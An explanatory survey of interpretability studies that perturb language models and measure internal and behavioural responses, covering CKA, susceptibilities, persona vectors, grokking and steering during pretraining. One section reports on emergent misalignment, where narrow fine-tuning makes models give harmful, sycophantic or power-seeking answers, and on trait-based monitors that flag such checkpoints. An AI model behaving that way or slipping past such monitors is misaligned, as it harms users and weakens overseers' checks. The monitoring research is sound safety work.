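In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 17 models' activations with and without various system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Prompts that restricted the model and prompts that told it "you have no restrictions" gave almost the same pattern of CKA similarity across layers (r = 0.997). Usama and Chang conclude that the two kinds of instruction use nearly identical pathways. But each pattern records only how far the layers moved from the version without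 a prompt, so movements in opposite directions could produce the same pattern. They also found that models in which system prompts changed more layers tended to change their replies more (a rank correlation of 0.76). They measured behaviour by the amount of text that changed, which also has no direction.

CKA can also make a proportional internal response look like a plateau when the disturbance is small, as can the cosine measure that Luick used. Usama and Chang proved that, for small disturbances, CKA's shortfall from 1 shrinks at least as fast as the square of the disturbance. In the example above, halving the disturbance cuts the shortfall from 0.2 to 0.017.

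With few tokens and long activations, the CKA score can be high even when the data are unrelated. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation of the score for unrelated random data. It is about 0.86 for 128 tokens with 768 numbers each, the dimensions of a short passage in the smallest GPT-2. Real activations aren't random noise, so the bias may differ, but a debiased version of CKA avoids the problem. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that the score can also be too low, because irrelevant noise can reduce it between otherwise identical representations.

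Typos also change how the text splits into tokens, so the 50th token of the clean passage may belong to a different word from the 50th token of the corrupted one. Chan and colleagues warn that their CKA values for four of the six corruptions reflect both this mismatch and real changes in the activations.

Their other internal reading was intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions a cloud of activations spreads into locally. For each activation, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, then calculated

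dimension = N / (sum of the logarithms of the N ratios)

In a space with many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest. The estimated dimension is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of these two distances, so an average of 0.1 gives 10 dimensions and 0.05 gives 20. This estimate captures even less of the change than CKA, because it never compares a token with its own disturbed version. The whole cloud of points could move elsewhere and keep its dimension. In GPT-2, random tokens raised the estimate most, while heavy character corruption lowered it in early layers.

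A larger change in dimension didn't mean a larger rise in loss. Random tokens changed the dimension more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but at 30% corruption they raised the GPT-2 models' loss by 0.86 less. The two families split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable.

A comparison within each model avoids that problem. Chan and colleagues replaced the same number of tokens, at the same positions, with either random substitutes or ones chosen to raise the loss. With 30% of tokens replaced, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 8.52 for the random substitutes and 11.03 for the chosen ones.

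### The layers that move most

The layer where the activations change most is not necessarily the one that causes an error. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, 2026) tested this on maths problems with typos, scanning errors, homophones and similar noise. At every layer, they measured how far the noise moved the average activation, using one minus the cosine similarity. They also patched in the clean activation and counted how many wrong answers became right.

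The two measures were negatively correlated across layers, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in Phi-3.5-mini and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B. Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi and at layer 1 in Llama.

A negative correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because neighbouring layers are so alike that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent layers. In Llama, the disturbance also grows with depth while patching becomes less effective, and any two quantities with opposite trends would correlate negatively, even if they were unrelated. Phi doesn't fit that explanation, since its disturbance is large in the early layers and then partly fades. Of the other three models, Mistral-7B showed a similar negative correlation, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost none, and Gemma-2-9B showed a positive one (0.39). In those three, however, even patching every layer at once restored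 at most 67% of the answers, so patching was an unreliable method.

A comparison between models also suggests that a larger internal change need not have a larger effect. With three further kinds of typo, the final-layer disturbance was roughly four to five times as large in Llama as in Phi, yet Llama kept 87–90% of its correct answers and Phi kept only 60–72%.

There may also be no single responsible layer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that patching recovered 72% of the failures in Llama-3-8B, 5% in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. It attributes the Mistral result to redundancy across layers. If so, a patch can fail to restore the answer even when the patched layer is relevant.

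Labiosa and colleagues also tested where a lasting repair would work. They trained adapters, small add-ons to a model's parameters, on groups of about five neighbouring layers and measured accuracy on noisy problems. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | First five layers | Worst group | Deepest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 |
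| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 |

Patching had worked best in the early layers of Phi and Llama, but adapters in those layers made the models worse, and adapters in somewhat later layers did more harm. A patch inserts the exact clean activation for one problem, whereas an adapter applies one learned correction to every input. A change to an early layer also disturbs all the layers after it. In tests on clean problems, adapters in the earliest layers caused the most disturbance.

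## Changes to training data and trained behaviour

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what every layer computes, so its effects last beyond a single run. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an already trained model to estimate the response to a change in the training data, which avoids training a new model for each size of change. They call the estimated response a susceptibility, after the quantity in physics that describes how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

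### Estimating a response without retraining

Let L(w) be the average loss of a model with weights w on its ordinary training data, and L′(w) its average loss on another dataset, such as computer code. If a share h of the training data comes from the other dataset, the average loss becomes

L_h(w) = (1 − h)L(w) + hL′(w) = L(w) + h·ΔL(w)

where ΔL = L′ − L. Baker and colleagues consider a probability distribution over many possible weights, called the posterior:

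p_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_h(w)) × prior(w)

The posterior gives more probability to weights with a lower loss, and the number nβ sets how strong this effect is. The prior describes which weights are plausible before any data is seen. The internal reading, c(w), is how much the loss on ordinary data rises when the weights of one component, such as an attention head, move away from their trained values while all other weights stay fixed.

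Mixing in the new data multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−nβh·ΔL(w)), after which all the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1. For small h, this factor is about 1 − nβh·ΔL(w). If ⟨ ⟩ stands for an average over the original posterior, the new average reading is

⟨c⟩_h ≈ (⟨c⟩ − nβh⟨c·ΔL⟩) / (1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨c⟩ − nβh(⟨c·ΔL⟩ − ⟨c⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of c and ΔL. The susceptibility χ is the change in the average reading per unit of h, divided by nβ:

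χ = −Cov(c, ΔL)

Everything on the right comes from the original posterior, so nobody has to train on the mixture. An invented example with three equally probable samples of weights shows the calculation:

| Sample | Component reading c | Loss change ΔL | c × ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 4/3 |

The covariance is 4/3 − 2 × 1 = −2/3, so the susceptibility is +2/3. Sample A has the lowest component reading but does worst on the new data. Adding that data moves probability from A towards C, which raises the average reading. The susceptibility is therefore positive when the new data would raise the component's expected loss and negative when the data would lower it.

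The new "dataset" can also be a single token in its context. In this case, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average susceptibility before interpreting the sign. A negative value then means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, which suggests that the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token.

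Sampling the entire posterior of a neural network is infeasible, so the researchers stay close to the trained weights w*. They use a bell-shaped prior centred on w*, which is equivalent to adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² to nβ·L(w). They then sample using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes many small steps to reduce this total and adds random noise at each one. For each head, they draw one set of samples in which only that head's weights vary, and take the average of ΔL from another set in which all weights vary. Their estimate therefore differs slightly from the ordinary covariance in the table.

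### Results in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. It was trained on text from the Pile, a public collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions. They measured every head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and calculated the principal components separately for each layer.

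The largest component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly separated the ends of words from word beginnings and spaces, and all the heads in a layer responded in much the same way. The next component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it divided the heads by function, separating the five that earlier work had linked to induction from the other eleven. The induction heads tended to favour repeated sequences, while the rest tended to suppress them. The same division appeared in all four training runs the researchers examined.

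The researchers also checked whether susceptibilities merely duplicate simpler measurements. In the comparisons they show, a head's susceptibility to a token was almost uncorrelated with the change in that token's loss when they ablated the head. The two methods measure different things, but the comparisons don't show which better describes what a head does.

Another check compared the susceptibilities of single tokens with those of whole datasets. Baker and colleagues had calculated the dataset susceptibilities for a 10% mixture, so the average over a dataset's tokens should be ten times as large. The fitted slope was 9.794, with a correlation of 0.958. This is good evidence that the estimates are consistent. But both sets of estimates come from samples around the original model, so the check doesn't test the effect of training on the mixture.

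The researchers also warn against comparing susceptibility sizes across datasets. A 10% admixture of text that resembles the training data is a much smaller change than a 10% admixture of very different text, even though h is 0.1 in both cases.

### The slope and the finite change

Susceptibility measures only the first-order response, the part proportional to h. It equals the gain at zero dose, up to the factor nβ. Taking a derivative assumes that the response is nearly linear for small enough h, so the method can't show how large h can get before the response stops being nearly linear.

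In the three-sample example, we can calculate the whole curve by applying the exact factor exp(−nβh·ΔL) instead of its approximation:

| Dose (nβh) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted change in the average reading | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Actual change | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

The prediction is accurate at small doses but more than double the actual value at a dose of 3, because the average can't exceed the highest reading in the sample. Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30, so a 10% admixture is also a dose of 3 in these units. Their estimates are not necessarily off by the same factor, because the response stays linear up to larger doses when ΔL varies less from sample to sample, and the invented example has a wide spread.

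Finding out what a finite change to the training data does requires retraining the model. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to identify tokens associated with induction, then trained new copies of the small transformer with those tokens at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, four models at each weight. At zero weight, induction heads hardly formed, and the final susceptibility to induction patterns was about a tenth of normal. At weights of two and four, the susceptibility rose sooner than normal but ended only slightly higher. Removing one unit of weight thus changed the final susceptibility far more than adding three. The number of induction heads did increase, from typically one at the normal weight to often three at four times that weight.

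The results of a second experiment partly contradicted its prediction. Small transformers trained to recognise correctly nested parentheses can learn the real rule or a shortcut, which is to check only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match. Wang and Murfet used training data that fit both rules, then added examples meant to discourage one or the other. As their internal measure, they used the local learning coefficient, which describes how tightly the data constrain the weights around a solution. Among solutions with equal loss, the theory favours the one with the lower coefficient.

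Examples meant to discourage the real rule worked as predicted, and all 100 retrained models learned the shortcut. Examples meant to discourage the shortcut should have raised its coefficient, but the coefficient fell for both solutions, and fell further for the real rule. Average accuracy on sequences that distinguish the rules still rose from 0.31 to 0.50, so the intervention had the intended effect, though not in the way predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. Retraining also starts from new random weights, whereas a susceptibility describes the region around a finished model's weights. The assumption that ordinary training finds the solutions a posterior favours is also a hypothesis, as they acknowledge.

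Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) also estimated the slope, or susceptibility, at many doses in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on random grids of occupied and empty sites, keeping only grids in which connected occupied sites reached from bottom to top. The dose was the probability that a site is occupied, from 0.35 to 0.60. The susceptibility was negative below about 0.475 and positive above it, so a slope estimated at one dose can have the wrong sign at another. The susceptibility shrank towards zero during training. These slopes don't form a single response curve, because Hitchcock and colleagues measured the loss on different grids at each dose.

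### Larger models and the problem of staying local

Most of this work uses very small models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as exponents in formulas and words that open a sentence. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of the groups also matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on a related model, which makes it less likely that the groups are products of the method. Calculating susceptibilities is expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost at about $5,000 for all 384 attention heads of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at one point in training.

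The largest retraining test, reported in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), used a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores, and such models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on "easy" comparisons, where the better answer is more elaborate, and "hard" comparisons, where the worse answer is more elaborate. They then chose weights to improve performance on the hard comparisons while worsening it on the easy ones, and retrained the model with five random seeds.

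| Comparisons | Original accuracy | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Equal style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The slopes were good enough for choosing a change in the data that moved accuracy in the intended directions at this scale. The table compares only two sets of weights, so it can't show whether doubling the reweighting would double the effect.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem with the sampling in Pythia-1B. The standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Tighter settings preserved the predictions, but the samples then followed only the prior and carried no information about the loss. They were studying the local learning coefficient, but susceptibilities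 rely on the same kind of sampling. If susceptibilities have the same problem, an estimate for a large model describes a wide region of possible weights and may not be the slope at the trained model.

They instead accepted only samples that left the predictions almost unchanged. When they moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average rise in loss usually matched a quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. The loss therefore rises with the square of a small change in the weights, even where a susceptibility correctly describes a response that is proportional to the change in the data.

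### Fine-tuning and persona vectors

Researchers can deliberately instil a behaviour in a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower dataset. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the resulting shift in a model's activations along the direction for a trait matches the change in its behaviour. They found the directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by prompting a model to show each trait or avoid it, then taking the difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies.

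They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that came in normal, mild and severe versions. Some datasets displayed one of the traits, while others contained errors in areas such as medicine, code or mathematics. For each resulting model, they took the change in average activation at the last token before the reply and projected it onto the trait's vector to get the shift. Another language model scored how strongly the replies showed the trait. Across the fine-tuned models, the shift and the score had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the trait and the original model.

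As a control, Chen and colleagues compared the shift for one trait with the score for another and found correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors are therefore partly specific to their traits, but this range overlaps the same-trait range of 0.76 to 0.97 because flawed training data often made several traits worse at once. A correlation of 0.76 also leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, and even 0.97 wouldn't establish a constant gain.

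Fine-tuning changes many things in the model, so some other change could cause both the shift and the behaviour. Chen and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models away from the trait, which reduced its expression. This shows that the direction still affects behaviour, but not that the shift accounts for all of the change in behaviour.

The measurement also works only if a vector from before fine-tuning keeps its meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since vectors from early in pretraining still steered OLMo-3-7B after all its later training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) maps the traits that models show by default and those that steering can change, but leaves open whether the whole map still holds after fine-tuning.

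### The same shift with different behaviour

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them every ten training steps. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the scored answers were misaligned.

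They tried to predict this rate from a persona vector for evil, made by Chen's method, and from seven directions of their own: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They fitted each predictor on four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets.

| Internal reading | Method of prediction | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
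|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the evil vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Shifts along seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Shifts along seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

The evil vector ranks checkpoints well, which agrees with Chen's correlations. But it flags a quarter of the safe ones, so a given shift doesn't reliably correspond to a given rate of misalignment. The last two rows show that a random forest did far better than a linear method with the same seven numbers. A random forest can fit thresholds and combinations of readings that a linear method can't, so this difference also counts against a simple proportional link. With seven random directions instead of the traits, even a random forest missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters too.

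Nghiem and colleagues then separated the effect of the training data's content from the effects of fine-tuning in general. They trained each model on either dangerous or benign answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while benign answers produced at most 0.46%. Benign training shifted Llama's seven readings 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen's 65% as far. If misalignment were proportional to the distance moved, the benign models would have been far more misaligned. The seven readings together distinguished most of these cases, because the two kinds of training produced different combinations of shifts.

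The relation also changes with the training method. With adapters, the shift built up over about 60 steps, but when the researchers trained all the weights, it levelled off within ten steps. A predictor fitted on adapters missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC of at least 0.92), so the change mainly affected the threshold.

The dose can also be the number of training examples. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports diminishing returns from using ten to a hundred times as many examples to train in a trait. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning on synthetic data mostly left traits unchanged or weakened them. The main exception was repeated training on preferences between answers, which could amplify a trait if each round continued from the previous round's model.

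### Tracing the effects of one example

Susceptibilities predict what would happen if one token counted slightly more in training. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, actually train on a single example and follow the effects to others. They might train a model to prefer "glam" to "duck" in the sentence "A ___ quacks", usually in one to five steps. The training minimises

log p(duck | context) − log p(glam | context)

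They then measure the same preference in other sentences:

transfer = log-odds of "glam" against "duck" after training − log-odds before

Suppose the log-odds rise from −8 to −5 in a sentence about ducklings, but only to −7.5 in one about roast duck. The transfer is 3 in the first sentence and 0.5 in the second, which suggests that the model represents the animal and the food differently.

Rozner and Shain designed their single-example method partly to avoid false discoveries. Distributed alignment search, a popular alternative, looks for a direction in the activations that produces a desired change in the output. Earlier researchers found that it can succeed even in networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. Rozner and Shain's method uses no labels and no information about which other sentences should change.

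One test compared the "-er" in words like "teacher" with the "-er" in words like "taller" by training RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, on each of 98 sentences separately and measuring the transfer to the others.

| Model | Transfer to the same use of "-er" | Transfer to the other use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.73 | 0.003 |
| Untrained | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Untrained, words share a token | 2.6 | 3.3 |
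| Untrained, no shared token | −0.12 | −0.08 |

The untrained model responds too, but its response depends on whether two words share a token, not on grammar. The probability that a pair with the same use shows more transfer than a pair with different uses was 0.89 in the trained model and 0.52 in the untrained one, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Four other models gave similar results. In a test on the senses of 20 ambiguous words, the corresponding figures were 0.69 to 0.87 for trained models and 0.50 to 0.56 for untrained ones.

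Simple similarity between activations distinguished the two uses of "-er" slightly to considerably better than the single-example method in all five models, if the researchers picked the best layer in hindsight. For word senses, the single-example method did better in three of the five. Its main advantage is that it shows how training on one sentence changes the model's behaviour on another, which similarity alone can't do.

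Rozner and Shain also followed a grammatical pattern through the training of Pythia-1.4B. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". Early in training, at step 512, training on one such sentence affected other sentences of this kind about as much as it affected closely matched sentences with nothing missing. By step 2,000, the effect on sentences with a missing word had begun to exceed the effect on the matched sentences, and by the end of training it was much stronger. The intervention hardly changed the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, which went from 23.58 to 23.60.

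The method works less well when a word has several tokens, and it doesn't locate the shared representation in the network. Each experiment uses only one training intensity, which the researchers tuned in advance. The results therefore show which behaviours change together, but not whether twice as much training on the example would produce twice the transfer.

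## Delayed responses

Every gain depends on when the researcher measures the response. An early measurement will make a slowly developing response look weak, and a late one may miss a response that fades quickly. The lag is the distance between a perturbation and its response, or between two responses to the same perturbation.

### Lag over layers, tokens and training

Across layers, the lag is the number of layers between the perturbed layer and the first one where the reading changes. A reading at the wrong depth can miss the response. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, told Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B that a researcher might inject a "thought", then added a concept vector to the activations and asked whether the model detected anything. When a model said no, they decoded each layer's activation as if it came from the final layer. In the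 middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Much of this signal had disappeared by the final layers.

Researchers can measure the lag as the number of tokens between the start of the perturbation and the response or, in a conversation, as the number of turns. Attention can carry information from the perturbed activations directly to later positions. The perturbation can also change a word in the reply, which then becomes part of the model's input, and an effect that spreads this way may take many words to appear.

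The lag over training is the number of steps between a perturbation and its response, or between an internal change and the associated behaviour. Researchers usually measure it on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a response first appears at the step-16,000 checkpoint and the previous checkpoint is from step 8,000, the timing is uncertain by up to 8,000 steps.

### Slow, weak or absent

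Suppose that a response approaches its full size gradually:

response at time t = G × dose × (1 − exp(−t/5))

Here t can count layers, tokens or training steps, and G is the gain once the response has fully developed.

| Time since the perturbation | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the full response | 18% | 33% | 63% | 86% | 98% |

With G = 10, doses of 1, 2 and 4 give readings of about 1.8, 3.6 and 7.3 at t = 1. The response is proportional to the dose, but the measured gain of about 1.8 is less than a fifth of the final gain, G. An immediate response with a gain of 1.8 would produce the same readings. A reading at t = 5 distinguishes the two, because by then the slow response has grown to 6.3 per unit of dose. Similarly, if two models have the same final gain, an early reading will make the slower one seem to respond more weakly.

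It is harder to tell a delayed response from an absent one, because a response might always arrive after the last reading. Suppose a measurement can detect a tenth of the expected response and has detected nothing by t = 20. If the response follows the same kind of curve, its time constant (5 in the formula above) must be more than about 190. This rules out a fast response of the expected size, but not a very slow one or one too small to detect. To call the result a delay, the researcher needs to see the response eventually arrive, at least in some runs, and at a size that random perturbations rarely produce.

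### Series that drift

Cross-correlation looks for a lag by sliding one series of measurements along another and finding the shift at which they correlate best. *Potential for early warning of viral influenza activity in the community* uses it to compare diagnoses in hospital emergency departments with laboratory results. The method requires series without trends, because any two steady trends correlate. If one series rises by 1 per step and another by 3, their correlation is exactly 1 at every lag, even if they are unrelated.

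*Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* traces the problem of correlations between unrelated time series to Yule, who wrote about "nonsense-correlations" a century ago. In *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level*, researchers simulated 10,000 random series with an upward drift and correlated each with the global mean sea level. More than half (5,432) had a correlation above 0.75. When they correlated year-to-year changes instead, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to zero, and the highest was 0.37.

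Independent time series can still correlate after their trends are removed. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* points out that independent copies of a predator–prey cycle often do. Testing many lags also makes a chance correlation more likely. Among 41 lags, from −20 to +20, about two correlations would exceed twice their standard error by chance.

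Many quantities drift as a model trains, including its loss and its accuracy on most tasks, so an internal measurement and a behavioural measurement that both rise across eight checkpoints are weak evidence of a link. A researcher who controls the perturbation can get better evidence by varying when it starts. If steering begins at token 50 in some runs and at token 150 in others, a response to the steering should start 100 tokens later in the second group, while a drift that was already under way should not change its timing.

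### Grokking

The best-understood case of internal change preceding behaviour comes from very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all possible pairs to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network soon got these pairs right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

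Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each input a and b by sines and cosines at five "key" frequencies, combines these, and scores each possible answer c by a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is one of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. Removing the key frequencies from the finished network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

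They then computed two internal measures on earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on those frequencies.

| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
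| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Loss on unseen pairs | High | High | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the general method developed inside the network while its ordinary losses hardly changed. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers. This is a real lag because a change in behaviour followed the internal change, and the ablations connect the two.

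The length of the delay depends on the training set-up. With weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the networks took much longer to generalise. With enough training data, the gap between seen and unseen pairs disappeared. Nanda and colleagues had to use the finished network to identify which frequencies to track, and their measurements can't predict when the jump will come. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

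### Three measures in Pythia

Xun (2026) looked for a similar order of events in language models and claimed, in the subtitle of *Lagged Coupling*, that "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal". Xun used six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with public checkpoints, and Xun used eight checkpoints for each size, from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

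There were four families of task. One tested a simple contrast between answer formats, and another added distracting surface cues. In the third, the correct answer conflicted with a learned prior. The fourth measured interference from related but incorrect patterns. Crossing the tasks with the sizes and checkpoints gives 192 units, for which Xun took three measurements:

- Internal readability is the AUROC of a linear probe trained to read the target variable from the residual stream.
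- Behavioural readability is the AUROC of the model's own answer margin, the correct answer's lead in logits.
- Causal efficacy is the average change in that margin when Xun adds the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activation.

Xun compared the steering effect e with the effects of random directions of the same length at the same layer:

z = (e − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

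A z between −2 and 2 counts as falling within the null band. The table shows two of the six models.

| Training step | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 143k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, behavioural AUROC | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 2.8B, steering z | −2.7 | −2.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 12B, behavioural AUROC | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
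| 12B, steering z | −0.1 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

At every model size from step 1,000 onwards, the probes scored at least 0.990 on the development data and at least 0.982 on the test data. Behavioural readability developed much later, and in the 12-billion-parameter model it passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the steering effect was within the null band.

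Xun preregistered two hypotheses, and both remained unresolved. The first was that the onset of controllability shifts with model size. The fitted slope was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second was that development moves consistently in one direction over training. Three model sizes met the criterion and three didn't, so there was no majority, and one of the three passed by only about six trillionths. By Xun's index, 66 of 191 units developed backwards.

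### Whether the steering effect arrives

The results support a lag between internal and behavioural readability, since both eventually appear. They don't support the claim about causation, because in most cells steering with these directions has no effect by step 143,000. It might begin to work later, or it might never work. Xun reports that the lag doesn't shrink in larger models, but the lag can't be measured in cells where the steering effect hasn't appeared.

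Even the five cells outside the null band are not clear evidence of an effect. About 4.55% of draws from a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so we would expect about 2.2 of the 48 cells to do so by chance. If the cells were independent, five or more would do so about 7% of the time. Only one of the five is positive, which is about the number expected by chance, and that effect was gone by the next checkpoint. Xun makes no claim about its timing.

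The four negative cells are harder to dismiss because they all come from steps 1,000 and 2,000. If they are real, then early in training, steering towards the answer made that answer less likely. This would count against the subtitle, since the probe direction in the 2.8-billion-parameter model would already have had a causal effect at step 1,000, the first checkpoint where anyone could read it.

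The probe already scored high at the first checkpoint, so readability must have reached its ceiling before the measurements began, and no causal effect measured at these checkpoints could have come first. Xun also reports that internal readability led in 11 of 11 "pattern-1" units, but the paper defines these as units whose milestones follow the expected order, so the count is not independent evidence for that order. Testing the probe on untrained networks would help, because it might be detecting a feature of the prompt's wording that requires no learning.

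The steering effects were also tiny. The largest anywhere on the grid was 0.016, which Xun says is at or below the noise floor (the median size of the effects of random directions) for the three largest models. But the noise floors Xun lists for these models are 0.0118, 0.0286 and 0.0328, so this is true of the two largest but not of the 2.8-billion-parameter one. In the two largest, the experiment could have missed an effect as big as any it found elsewhere.

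The added vector has length 1 in every model, which is probably a small fraction of a whole activation's length, so adding it may not move the activation out of the flat region around its original value. Xun replies that the effects stayed flat at all the strengths tested, but the paper doesn't list those strengths. The vector's size relative to the model's own activity also changed during training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so the added vector went from about 26 times that size to less than half of it.

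Xun calls this component "headroom" and attributes the lag to its growth. On this account, the model represents the variable more and more strongly while its output depends on the variable less and less. The evidence is that the steering effect stays below 0.11% of headroom. But that percentage divides a change in logits by a length in activation space, and if the effect is only noise, the ratio stays small because headroom grows.

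Finally, the probe's direction may be a poor one for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary probes include directions with little influence on later computation. Restricting probes to more influential directions improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, and mostly preserved the probes' accuracy. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that some concepts are present in early layers, but steering with them works only in late layers, where they line up with the output. It could also predict which concepts steer the fully trained Pythia-2.8B more efficiently, so Xun's null result doesn't mean that Pythia models can't be steered.

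Xun's data fit the narrower conclusion that a direction can classify these tasks almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for steering them. Xun also found a problem that could produce a false lag in any study of this kind. Some public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B had different labels but identical weights, and a separate report found no change between steps 0 and 6,300. In a study that used those files, the model would appear to stay the same and then change suddenly. Xun caught the error by comparing the files' contents and used an intact copy.

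### Steering that arrives late

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how steering effects develop during training, which Xun later described as unmeasured. They took checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter CrystalCoder every 15,000 steps and briefly fine-tuned each one on dialogue. At each checkpoint, they found a direction for an emotion from contrasting scenarios and steered the model with it. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before then. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave weaker results.

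She et al. used a much stronger intervention than Xun. They multiplied the direction by 40 and added it in the top ten layers, although elsewhere in the paper they report about 10 as the best multiplier for this model. However, their finding that early steering towards correct answers reduced accuracy on reasoning questions resembles Xun's four negative cells.

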